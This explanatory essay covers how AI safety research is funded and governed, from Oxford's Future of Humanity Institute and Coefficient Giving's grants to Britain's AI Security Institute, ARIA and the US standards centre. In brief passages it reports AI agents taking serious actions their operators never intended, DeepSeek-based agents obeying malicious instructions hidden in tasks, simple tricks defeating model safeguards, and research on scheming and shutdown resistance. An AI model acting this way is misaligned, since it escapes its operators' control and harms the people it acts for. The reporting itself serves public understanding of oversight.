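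The freezes began more than two years before Bostrom's email became public, and also before Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business collapsed in 2022, so neither event can explain them. The collapse embarrassed FHI because Bankman-Fried had been planning large donations to causes like its own, and both events may have made a rescue harder. A long administrative quarrel, with fault on both sides, fits the dates better. None of these accounts shows that Oxford objected to any of FHI's findings.

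Ough pointed out in 2024 that the Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventionally academic body, had survived in the same faculty. The institute closed in July 2025. Its *History of GPI* gives no reason for the closure but lists papers in leading philosophy and economics journals, so a good academic record was evidently not enough to keep it open.

Universities can be good hosts. After the Second World War, the head of Cambridge's physics department spoke up for the molecular biologists there, and a public research council funded them. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford had money and fame but, it seems, no powerful supporter in its faculty, which controlled its appointments and grants. By 2022 FHI could not update its own website. A new institute would be wise to settle in advance who can stop it hiring, and what happens to its money if the university closes it.

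The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. He was already a senior professor in AI, the field the centre was meant to influence, and had co-written its best-known textbook. His standing gave the centre inside support that FHI lacked. Such an arrangement depends heavily on one person, but a department will find it harder to treat a colleague's students as outsiders.

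### Nonprofits, shared offices and forums

In a closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute noted that topics once "at the margins of a single philosophy department" had spread to AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and specialised academic centres.

Independent nonprofits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests the most capable AI models, try to combine academic freedom with a faster pace. Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently founded Apollo, argued for more of them in *There should be more AI safety orgs*. He guessed that there were two to twenty times as many people able to do useful work as places for them, but admitted that he had no solid method and that starting Apollo had biased him. He argued that failure would do little harm, because people who lost their jobs could take their new skills elsewhere. He suggested that funders offer small groups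 $100,000 to $300,000 a person to try an idea for a year.

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened a shared office for small organisations in September 2023, which soon housed Apollo and several training programmes. According to Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who helped to found it, LISA offers desks, meals, talks and help with visas. It also planned to act as a legal employer and to receive grants for groups too new to have set up a charity. A university would provide most of these services, but LISA has no faculty to judge whether research fits its discipline.

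However, LISA selects residents partly for "cultural fit" and agreement with its mission, and asks for references from mentors on MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers. Fox and colleagues say they want to guard against groupthink by supporting a wide range of research, but people already in the field decide who can join LISA.

MATS has become a major way into the field. Its applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and by late 2025 it was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where they can get detailed comments within days. LessWrong grew out of a blog that FHI helped to start in 2006. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong, and working on alignment professionally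 is not enough by itself.

### Is the field too insular?

*Transformer*'s main criticism is that this separate world lets a few ideas dominate without enough scrutiny. Many researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area share offices, friends and sometimes homes. Critics cite as an example mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by examining its inner workings. Language-processing researchers complained that newcomers to the subject ignored mainstream venues and kept rediscovering existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and grant-makers associated with them.

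Other critics compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with studies of ape language from about fifty years ago. The ape researchers badly wanted to find language and read too much into what they saw. The critics worried that a small group of researchers who often wrote papers together, and who all expected dangerous AI soon, could make a similar mistake. They took the risk seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

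Researchers in the field reply that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Hobbhahn told *Transformer* that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, and some overworked reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT. Nonprofit staff avoid the pressure to collect publications and credentials, and they can work on a subject before any university department has a post for it. That mattered a great deal when academics considered AI safety fringe.

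Researchers can post a paper online and submit it to a conference the same week, so speed is a good reason to publish before peer review but not to skip it. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that people outside universities gave him for not publishing this way. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy. Training can easily fix the second problem. The first reflects insularity, which is risky in a field whose conclusions are supposed to guide companies and governments.

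### An ordinary scientific audience

Researchers who want to reach outsiders now have more places to publish than Yudkowsky had in 2000. The large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, accept safety papers. Two professional societies, the AAAI and the ACM, have run an annual conference on AI, ethics and society since 2018. Elliott Thornley of the Global Priorities Institute and colleagues presented work on designing AI agents that would not resist being turned off at the Technical AI Safety Conference in 2025.

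Philosophy journals have gone further in publishing both sides. In 2024 *Philosophical Studies* published a paper by Thornley on why it is hard to design a useful machine that will let people shut it down, and David Thorstad's "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", which disputes the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself. Both came from the Global Priorities Institute, a university institute that funded Thorstad's sceptical work although much of its support came from people worried about AI.

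Universities have since hired researchers in the field. Krueger has a post in Montreal, and Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, was about to take one up at Boston University when *Transformer* published its article. Saphra called safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. There are too few people to supervise them, which has pushed some academics into mechanistic interpretability. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe said this work was attractive partly because students need advisers and funders need people to fund.

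Most people have usually seen the important papers on social media before the conference, but acceptance still shows outsiders that someone independent has read the work. A professor can also supervise students for decades without persuading a donor to renew a grant.

### How much depends on one funder?

Most of the nonprofits have no such security, and many rely on the same donor, Coefficient Giving. It works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It also has strong ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money. Coefficient Giving spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023 and was probably the largest such funder in the world, according to an analysis quoted in Longterm Wiki, an online reference work.

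It has grown enormously since then. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives these figures for four large funders:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

Coefficient provided about 82% of what these four gave in 2025 and expected to provide about 59% in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $34 million in 2025, and about $29 million (86%) of that went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area*. Counting that money would lower Coefficient's 2025 share to about 77%, and counting smaller donors would lower it further. These figures are rough, because the *Bulletin* may count some money twice, and *Transformer* found only about $205 million in Coefficient grants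 for "navigating transformative AI" from January 2024 to late 2025. Even so, a nonprofit that Coefficient turned down in 2025 had few other places to ask for a large sum.

### How a dominant funder shapes the agenda

Another analysis quoted in Longterm Wiki found that Open Philanthropy made $28 million in technical AI safety grants in 2024, and that 68% of the money went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. This may have been a wise choice, since such tests are useful to governments and companies. But it left $9 million for all other technical work, including mathematical theories of alignment. The figures don't show how many ideas for such theories Open Philanthropy turned down, or how many researchers proposed a test because they thought it would get funded.

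In July 2026 Resolution, a nonprofit established the month before, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Its researchers include Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution explains in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs.

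Resolution plans to use AI systems to help its researchers develop alignment theories and test them in rigorous experiments. Its founders think AI can now make real progress on theory, and that theory offers more ways to check an answer than trying to raise a test score does. A mathematical proof is either valid or not, whereas a model can get a better safety score without becoming safer. They also promise to look for evidence that alignment is difficult, so finding it would count as a result.

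The terms compare well with many that earlier funders set. The announcement does not tie the extra $52 million to particular findings, and the base grant is large enough for Resolution to hire people for slow work. Weaver's typical grant in the 1930s, by contrast, covered one specified project for three years. But Coefficient is Resolution's only initial funder, and because Resolution pays well above the usual nonprofit salaries, it will be expensive to keep going if Coefficient loses interest. Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources once it has results. It will also make some grants of its own, so part of Coefficient's money will reach other researchers through people Coefficient chose.

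Resolution went from its first conversation with Coefficient to a confirmed grant in six weeks, which is admirably fast, especially beside FHI's 308 emails. A public agency would probably have taken much longer. That speed also means a few people at one organisation could commit nearly six times as much as the technical grants counted for 2024. The field gains years if they are right about theory, but if they are wrong, they may draw many of its best researchers into the same mistake, with no second funder of similar size to back the alternative.

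A dominant funder also influences the field through personal ties. METR has hired people from Coefficient, and it began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. According to *Transformer*, people generally handle these connections in good faith, though they at least look like conflicts of interest. *Transformer* published this critical article even though, as it discloses, Coefficient is its main funder. This suggests that Coefficient tolerates criticism, but a grantee that gets less public attention might be more cautious.

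### New donors

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving itself asked other funders to join the field. The largest new source of funding in 2026 is the OpenAI Foundation, which is expected to provide $250 million. By the *Bulletin*'s count, it has only two staff working on AI safety grants, compared with Coefficient's 70. A team that small will probably have to make a few very large grants or rely on other people's judgement. Resolution's founders also thought that a surge in donations might follow Anthropic's initial public offering.

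This money would make researchers less dependent on Coefficient but more dependent on fortunes made from AI. The OpenAI Foundation controls the company whose models many safety researchers study, and Anthropic's shareholders benefit when its models sell. Such donors may sincerely want the technology to be safe, but they are unlikely to be equally keen on every line of research, including work that might show their companies should stop training larger models.

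LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, has a more varied group of funders. Yoshua Bengio launched it in June 2025 with about $30 million. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) lists among the donors the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, which is associated with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Coefficient also gave money. LawZero is building "Scientist AI", a system with no goals or memory of its own, meant to explain the world and act as a check on other AI systems.

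The Gates Foundation added a grant that August, taking the total above $35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. LawZero (2025) said the money would pay for safety benchmarks and algorithms, and that Scientist AI could also help with drug discovery. That claim may be true, and it makes sense to mention it to a foundation known for its work on health. But a research agenda can start to drift when researchers appeal to a funder's interests, as FHI found when it studied insurance for Amlin.

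*Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, in The Logic, reported that Canada's government signed a letter of intent in February 2026 to become a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. LawZero could not yet say how much it was asking for. With several donors and a government behind it, LawZero could survive losing any one of them more easily than Resolution could survive losing Coefficient. However, $35 million is less than a third of Resolution's base grant, and Bengio, a Turing Award winner, can approach donors who would never meet the founder of an unknown new institute.

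## What have Britain's state-backed bodies done for AI safety research, and how free are they?

Britain's government set up its own laboratory, whereas Canada's offered to help an existing one. In 2023 Britain gave a small taskforce £100 million to study the most advanced AI models. That November, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

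Two other public bodies also matter to the field. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) operates under its own Act of Parliament and funds ambitious research, including a large AI safety programme. The Alan Turing Institute is a charity that relies heavily on public grants. Ministers have a different kind of influence over each of the three.

### A laboratory inside government

The AI Security Institute began as a directorate of the science department, so its staff worked for the government and a minister answered for what they did. It was never an arm's-length body, which ministers fund without making its individual decisions. In 2026 a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took over responsibility for science. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, holds posts both there and in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. AJ Bell's *UK PM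 acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson boasting of "the best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally".

According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest Budget added £500 million to the £200 million from the previous Spending Review. The new money has to cover cyber defences that use AI and the protection of local services such as hospitals and schools, as well as tests of the most advanced models. The announcement does not give the institute's share, so its budget is unclear.

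The AI Security Institute had more than 30 researchers by May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. It now has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Its leaders have been close to the intelligence services and the prime minister. Adam Beaumont, an interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, which intercepts foreign communications. In May 2026 Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to Keir Starmer, then prime minister, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported. Researchers rarely have such access to a prime minister, but someone who helps to make a government's policy is badly placed to criticise it in public.

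Much of the institute's research is testing. In April 2024 it tested publicly available models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of their safeguards, and their ability to act on their own. Some models answered expert-written questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with doctorates, and simple tricks got past every model's safeguards.

Later work tracks how models' abilities change over time. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Most of the newest models were well above that trend. The institute has also compared closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about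 as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A government can use such figures to estimate how long it has to prepare before an ability found in a closed model becomes available to everyone.

The institute released its main testing tool, Inspect, as open-source software in 2024. A researcher using Inspect builds a test from a set of tasks, a procedure for putting them to the model, and a rule for scoring the results. The procedure may let the model run code or use other tools. Because Inspect is open source, a small university group can repeat a government test and check the result. The tool may prove to be the institute's most durable contribution, because a minister cannot withdraw the copies other people already have.

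The AI Security Institute chooses subjects by considering how severe a harm could be, whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse, and whether a government body is the best one to work on it. Its policy is not to publish the full scope of its methods and objectives, because the work is sensitive. Withholding details is reasonable for a test of what a model knows about making pathogens, but it also means that outsiders cannot compile a complete list of what the institute studies, let alone what it has decided not to study.

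### From "safety" to "security"

Peter Kyle, then science secretary, changed the institute's name on 14 February 2025. He announced a joint team with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. He also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, argued in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* that the partnership signalled a turn towards military and national security uses of AI. It added that frontier models have weaknesses that could themselves endanger national security.

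Ten days after the name change, Kyle wrote in a letter that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people using them. The new name could easily have meant a narrower job, because people usually associate security with deliberate harm. *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), explains that the government had earlier defined AI safety as preventing and reducing harm from AI, "whether accidental or deliberate".

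The institute's later work largely supports what he said. Risks from autonomous systems remained one of its priorities, and within six months it had started a fund for alignment research. It also continued to study social questions. In December 2025 *Science* published the institute's study of how AI models persuade people, in which nearly 77,000 participants discussed political issues with 19 models. Training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

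Research on bias was the clearest loss. The minister, Kyle, publicly ruled the subject out, which is agenda control, though a mild form. He said he wanted to concentrate on the most serious risks, and universities and regulators could still study biased software.

The institute changed its name three days after an AI summit in Paris, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, had complained of too much hand-wringing about safety. Some observers took the new name as a gesture to Washington, but it did not guarantee the institute access to American models.

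### Who chooses the Alignment Project's research?

In October 2024 the institute invited researchers to apply for grants of up to £200,000 each for work on making society more resilient to AI. In July 2025 it launched the much more ambitious Alignment Project, which started with £15 million and offered up to £1 million per project. Its partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, bringing the fund to £27 million, and the institute announced a first group of 60 projects in eight countries.

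Before inviting applications, the institute published a list of problems it wanted people to work on, drawn from subjects as far apart as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. The list also helped to recruit researchers. A complexity theorist who had never thought about AI could see which problem in her own subject might help, much as Lagrange could see from the Paris academy's notice that the Moon's motion needed explaining. Applicants sent short proposals, and the institute asked the most promising applicants for full ones, which experts reviewed.

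OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. It said that its money would pay for more of the projects that had already passed review, and that it did not influence the selection. This is a good arrangement, since a company that pays after projects are chosen has little chance to reject an awkward one. But the fund's advisory board included Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who also sat on OpenAI's board. Nothing suggests that he favoured any applicant, but the fund would look more independent if none of its advisers sat on a donor's board.

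Company partners are more likely to have influenced the list of problems than the choice of projects. The fund pays for research on making powerful models safe, which the companies also want. An academic who asks whether companies should stop training larger models would have to seek funding elsewhere. The fund offers technical alignment researchers a public alternative to Coefficient Giving, but Coefficient's grant to Resolution alone is several times the fund's size.

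### Seventeen days in the autumn of 2026

No British law obliges a company to let the institute test a model. At the Bletchley summit several companies agreed to allow testing before release, but the agreement was voluntary. In 2024 MPs were worried by reports that some developers had not given the institute access, according to Computer Weekly. Access had improved by May 2026, when a minister told Parliament that the institute was one of the few laboratories in the world to have worked with every frontier company before release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that this included work on Anthropic's Mythos model.

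Four months later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. The company said that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them.

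The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an American official who explained the request by saying "Because they're American companies" and added that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

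On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and American developers could again give the institute early access to their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). This came seventeen days after the first newspaper report, but the interruption probably lasted longer, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before that report appeared. The reversal allowed companies to share their models but did not require them to.

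The American government had a defensible reason. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, the country where it was built will want to repair its own systems first. But even a short delay can make this kind of testing useless, because its purpose is to find problems before the public gets the model. After release, the institute can study the model as a customer, but other customers can already use any dangerous ability it has.

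A foreign government stopped the tests by making a request to two private companies that had cooperated before. The British government wanted the tests done and, though it funds the institute, had not tried to restrict the institute's work. The institute could still study open-weight models, which nobody could withhold, but it estimated that they were months behind closed models.

### What MPs want to change

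In November 2024 Kyle said that the government would make the companies' voluntary promises legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, but neither happened. When asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That approach suits a hospital buying diagnostic software, but it does not help someone who wants to examine a general-purpose model before anybody has bought it.

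The case for a law gained support after September. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of eleven MPs from three parties, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The MPs called the institute's work "invaluable" but found that it depended on voluntary cooperation and access to talented staff. Cooperation could not guarantee that companies would share models before release or disclose incidents, and it did not settle what would happen if the institute judged a model dangerous and its developer disagreed. At present the institute can warn the company and tell ministers, but nobody has the power to halt the release.

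The committee identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection, statutory access to models and independent checks on companies' safety claims. It wants the law to guarantee access to models, and a regulator separate from the institute to enforce the rules.

There is a good argument for keeping the two jobs apart. Companies may explain a model's weaknesses more frankly to scientists who cannot fine them. Ministers would also find it harder to influence a test result if the testers did not also decide what to do about it. But few people know how to test frontier models, so a new regulator would either compete with the institute for them or depend on its findings anyway.

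A legal right of access would not have fully solved the problem in September. The committee acknowledged that most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country. A company would then have to choose between a British law and a White House request, and it might release its models late in Britain or not at all. Companies would take the threat more seriously if several large markets made the same demand.

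MPs have had trouble getting access to the institute. On 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting it had requested almost two months earlier had been confirmed only that week. If the institute had more independence from ministers, it would need to answer to Parliament more promptly.

### A warning the prime minister wanted published

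On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors briefed the prime minister on the growing risks from AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof these methods would work for more powerful systems.

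The letter to the prime minister said that neither the companies nor the institute could yet promise to keep stronger systems under control. This was unusually blunt for a government body, given that ministers have promoted AI as a source of economic growth and the institute's staff help developers to improve their safeguards.

Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, which came out the next day as he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. There he announced a new cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The warning therefore supported a policy he was already announcing. The air force similarly welcomed Wohlstetter's advice to move its bombers, since this let it keep them. A letter that a prime minister wanted to keep private would better test the institute's freedom.

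The institute has shown some candour about a mistake of its own, even though it depends on its reputation for careful testing. When Narayan told Parliament in September about AI agents that had taken serious actions their operators never intended, he listed incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself.

The institute's independence may become harder to protect as it takes on more duties. Burnham has asked it to publish details of new international safety standards before the next G20 meeting, and he is offering its help to other countries and to AI companies. If the institute helps to write a standard that the government then spends a year negotiating, its scientists may be reluctant to report that the standard does not work.

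### ARIA's legal freedom and its chair's new job

ARIA has protections that the institute lacks. Parliament created it under a 2022 Act to fund research with a high risk of failure but large potential benefits, and the government gave it an initial £800 million. Ministers appoint the chair but cannot choose ARIA's projects, although they can give it directions on national security grounds. The Act also prevents them from dissolving it for ten years. ARIA is exempt from freedom of information law and the usual public procurement rules, which saves it time but makes it harder for outsiders to examine its decisions.

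Its best-known work on AI safety is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme designed by David Dalrymple. Dalrymple wanted to give AI systems something closer to the safety guarantees that engineers expect of bridges. In outline, the method works as follows:

1. Researchers write a mathematical model of the setting in which the AI system will act, such as an electricity grid.
2. They state precisely which outcomes are unacceptable, for example a blackout.
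3. The AI system proposes an action, with a proof that the chance of an unacceptable outcome, according to the model, stays below an agreed limit.
4. A much simpler program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

The main attraction is that nobody needs to understand or trust the AI system, because the checker rejects a wrong proof however capable the system that wrote it. The guarantee is only as good as the mathematical model, though. Engineers can describe a grid fairly well, but nobody knows how to describe a whole society in enough detail to prove that an action will not harm it. An ordinary review panel might have rejected the programme for that reason, but ARIA could accept the risk because Parliament had told it to expect failures.

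None of this protected ARIA from a conflict of interest at the top. Matt Clifford, its founding chair, had also written the government's AI strategy and advised the prime minister on AI. In 2026 he took a job at Anthropic, one of the companies whose systems ARIA's research is meant to make safer. The dates come mainly from a letter by the science minister, McDonald (2026):

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
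|---|---|
| 31 July | Officials learned that Clifford intended to join Anthropic |
| August | They agreed safeguards that would let him stay as chair |
| 2 September | His new job became public |
| 4 September | The chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, wrote to ministers about it |
| 6 September | Clifford decided to resign |
| 18 September | McDonald explained the safeguards to the committee |
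| 6 November | End date for his transition period as chair |

In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah described the Anthropic post as a "global lobbying role" and said the conflict was clear. Clifford said he was resigning as ARIA's chair so that the Anthropic job would not distract from the agency's work, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

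The safeguards for his last two months were fairly strict. He had to stay out of any decision that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic, and ARIA could not agree any partnership with the company. He could not use ARIA's information or his position to help Anthropic, including with its fundraising. ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it had applied these rules.

Some of these restrictions were easy to check. Minutes can show whether a chair left the room, and it is easy to establish whether a partnership exists. But nobody can readily check how a person uses knowledge he already has, and Clifford himself had to judge whether Anthropic's public positions conflicted with his duties. The ban on partnerships also prevented ARIA from making a new agreement with a leading AI company, even if its researchers would have benefited.

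Nothing in McDonald's letter indicates that Clifford favoured Anthropic. Officials' handling of the decision is more troubling. They dealt with it privately for a month and concluded that he could remain as chair. He resigned four days after the public found out and two days after Onwurah objected. Onwurah had also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having someone leave the room. McDonald's reply did not set such a limit, though he ordered a review of how his department deals with conflicts of interest. An agency exempt from freedom of information requests needs a clear limit more than most, because the public has fewer ways to discover a conflict.

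### The Alan Turing Institute and defence

The Alan Turing Institute has the most formal independence of the three bodies. It is a charity with its own trustees, who must by law serve its charitable purposes. It opened in 2015 as the national institute for data science and added AI two years later. Its researchers wrote guidance on AI ethics and safety for the public sector in 2019, before the government had a safety institute. In 2024 a public research council promised it £100 million over five years.

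In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, saying that the institute should concentrate on defence and national security. He suggested that it needed leaders with the right background for the change and said that the government might review its long-term funding. In August some staff complained to the Charity Commission that the institute was in danger of collapse, and accused its leadership of misusing public money and running a toxic workplace. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she was stepping down.

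Kyle was only one cause of the crisis. Dozens of employees had already written to the trustees in 2024 to say they lacked confidence in the leadership, and critics had long complained that the institute took on too many small projects. A minister may reasonably decide that the country needs more defence research, but Kyle could have funded it with a new grant and left the trustees to decide the rest. Instead, he linked the research subject, the choice of leaders and the existing grant in one letter.

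The institute has since put defence and national security at the centre of its plans, while keeping some work on health and the environment. The defence work could still help AI safety research, for example through studies of how AI attacks computer networks or how soldiers come to rely too much on automated advice. Research on how public services should use AI fits the new priorities less well. The trustees were legally free to refuse Kyle's request, but refusing would have risked the institute's largest source of money.

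## How have state AI safety bodies fared in the United States and elsewhere?

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards for industry. Three years later the institute had its third name. Without passing a law, politicians had changed its mission, its leaders and what it could publish.

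### A small office in a standards agency

NIST was a sensible host because its standards are mostly voluntary, so companies had little reason to fear sharing information with it. But the institute grew out of an executive order by President Joe Biden, which any later president could revoke, and Congress gave it only about $10 million for 2024. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from Biden's White House. Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, became its head of AI safety.

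In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute study their major new models before and after release. That autumn it tested a version of Claude jointly with its British counterpart. It also organised a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and charities to help develop ways of measuring AI.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and Kelly left the next month. In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent the consortium's members a new research agreement that dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and left out work on labelling AI-generated content. The agreement also asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". Members took part at their own expense, so a university that disliked the terms could continue its research outside the consortium, though it would lose its say in the government's standards.

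In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would still test for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but it would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies.

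The centre then did real testing, but with a narrower choice of subjects. That September it reported on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The report was useful to anyone considering DeepSeek, but readers learned much less about the weaknesses of the American models, which served as the baseline.

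### More models to test, less to publish

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the centre test their models before release. The centre had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the new administration's instructions.

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI in April, but officials reportedly pushed him out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then took over as acting director.

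On 2 June Trump signed an order inviting companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order gave the main tasks to other agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the agency that protects civilian computer networks were to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* explains that the NSA would decide which models were advanced enough to count. Its director would also decide when developers and researchers could see the assessments. The NSA had tried to get similar control over academic cryptography fifty years earlier, but failed.

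A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office later asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain's testers.

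The administration had a serious reason to withhold details, but not whole reports. Officials worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and an attacker could learn from a detailed report which model to use. Britain's institute keeps its most sensitive methods private and still publishes how quickly models' cyber abilities are growing. Some officials also thought the order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing.

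Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president, opposed the halt. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces his letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. Budd welcomed the NSA's involvement but argued that open findings help other researchers and companies, and that the centre's reports had warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models. OpenAI also asked the government to strengthen the centre. A company might want this because a respected public tester can vouch for its products, but it would also have to accept any embarrassing results.

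### How complete was the silence?

In November an Associated Press report, carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), overstated the case when it described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. NIST's list of publications includes assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August. Both are open-weight models, so a public report revealed little confidential information.

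The centre also kept publishing advice. In October it joined the NSA and others to issue guidance on preparing for and managing AI incidents, according to NSA (2026). On 24 November it released a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using an AI system. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Outside researchers can use such guidance to improve their own tests, but they cannot learn from it what the government found out about a particular American model before its release.

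The testing rules were not public either. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but still had not released it in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether a company had followed it.

The "SI" in the draft guide's title stands for "Super Intelligence". In September Trump ordered the executive branch to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name is confusing because researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than humans. But it matters less than the 2025 renaming, which came with a new mission.

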